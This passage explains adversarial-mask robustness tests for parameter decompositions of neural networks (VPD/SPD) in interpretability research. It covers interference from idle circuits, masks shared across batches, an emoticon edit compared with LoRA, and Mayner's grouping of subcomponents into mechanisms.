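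### Why full robustness may be too much to ask

A perfect score against every adversary might not be desirable. In some theoretical models, a network holds more circuits than it has neurons, so circuits have to share neurons. Any given input uses only a few circuits, but each of the others still adds a little interference to the output. This interference is harmless because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

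Suppose the circuit in use contributes 10 to the output, and 10,000 idle circuits contribute 0.01 each, half of them positive and half negative.

| Masks on the idle circuits | Total interference | Output |
|---|---|---|
| all on | 0 | 10 |
| all off | 0 | 10 |
| random | typically about 0.3 either way | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| only the positive ones on | 50 | 60 |

An adversary free to choose any masks will find the case in the last row. Under the strict condition, nearly all the idle circuits would count as needed, although each contributes only a thousandth of what the active circuit does, so the explanation of this one output would have to include almost the whole network.

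The problem gets worse as models grow. With 100 times as many idle circuits, the random interference would grow tenfold, to about 3, but the adversary's total would grow a hundredfold, to 5,000. A level of robustness that is reasonable for a small model could therefore be unreachable for a large one.

The four-unit network also has parts that cancel, and there the adversary's objection was valid. That case differs from interference in size, since 2 and −2 are large next to an output of 3. The two cases may also differ in whether the cancellation is systematic. If interference is really noise, a circuit that adds 0.01 on one text may subtract 0.01 on the next, and a mask that does great damage on the first text will do little on the second.

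This is why Bushnaq and colleagues require the evaluation adversary to make the same choice for every text in the batch. Suppose the signs of the 10,000 contributions are unrelated across 128 texts. A typical circuit's average contribution is then only about 0.01/√128, or 0.0009, in either direction. If the adversary keeps the circuits with positive averages, it raises the output by about 3.5 per text instead of 50. The adversary can still expose a faulty decomposition with a shared choice. If units 2 and 3 cancel on every input, switching off unit 3 raises every output by 2, regardless of batch size.

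The adversary that produced the divergence of 40.2 had to share its choices in this way, so noise peculiar to single texts probably doesn't explain all of the divergence. It could still explain some, because sharing reduces but doesn't eliminate what an adversary can gain from noise.

### How much robustness is enough?

Sharing masks across a batch does not settle what standard a decomposition must meet. In the interference example, a batch of 12,800 texts would cut the adversary's gain from 3.5 to about 0.35, so the same decomposition could fail with a small batch and pass with a large one. The number of steps matters just as much, as the table of divergences shows. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer.

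They suggest starting from how people will use the decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology. The edited model should then behave normally on everything else. This particular removal is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would probably be limited to that text. A systematic fault, however, could spoil the edit on many texts. On this view, a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations people actually perform are unlikely to break it.

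This is sensible for planned edits but harder to apply to explanations. A researcher who combines the kept sets of thousands of texts needs all the unions of those sets to work, and nobody can list them in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues name this as their main uncertainty.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried one edit. Six subcomponents in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. The researchers changed the output of one subcomponent to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o". They compared this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small change to a model's weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour that seemed to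 have its own subcomponents.

The test may also be too strict because it masks every subcomponent separately. A mechanism can consist of several subcomponents in different matrices, and the adversary can keep some of them and drop the rest. If the masks covered whole mechanisms, the adversary would have fewer combinations to choose from. VPD groups subcomponents into mechanisms only after training, so it can't use the groups to limit the adversary.

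Mayner tested ways of forming these groups in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, which appears on the website of Goodfire, the company that developed VPD. In toy models with known mechanisms, grouping subcomponents that are important at the same time recovered the mechanisms with a score of 0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Mayner had to exclude ten output matrices from the five VPD decompositions because their outputs didn't align well enough with the known mechanisms. None of the 15 SPD decompositions needed this. The right decomposition of the output matrix was already in doubt for this kind of toy model, so the failures are a reason for caution more than proof of a fault in VPD.

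On the 67-million-parameter model, the same grouping method damaged the model's predictions less than two gradient-based alternatives did. For "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected groups alone restored 99.9% of the log-probability of "her" that the model lost when everything was off. Removing them from the full model lowered that log-probability by 14.2, which divides the probability by more than a million. Mayner showed that the groups were close to sufficient with everything else off and necessary with everything else on. Neither test covers the combinations in between, which an adversary used to damage the six subcomponents for the princess.
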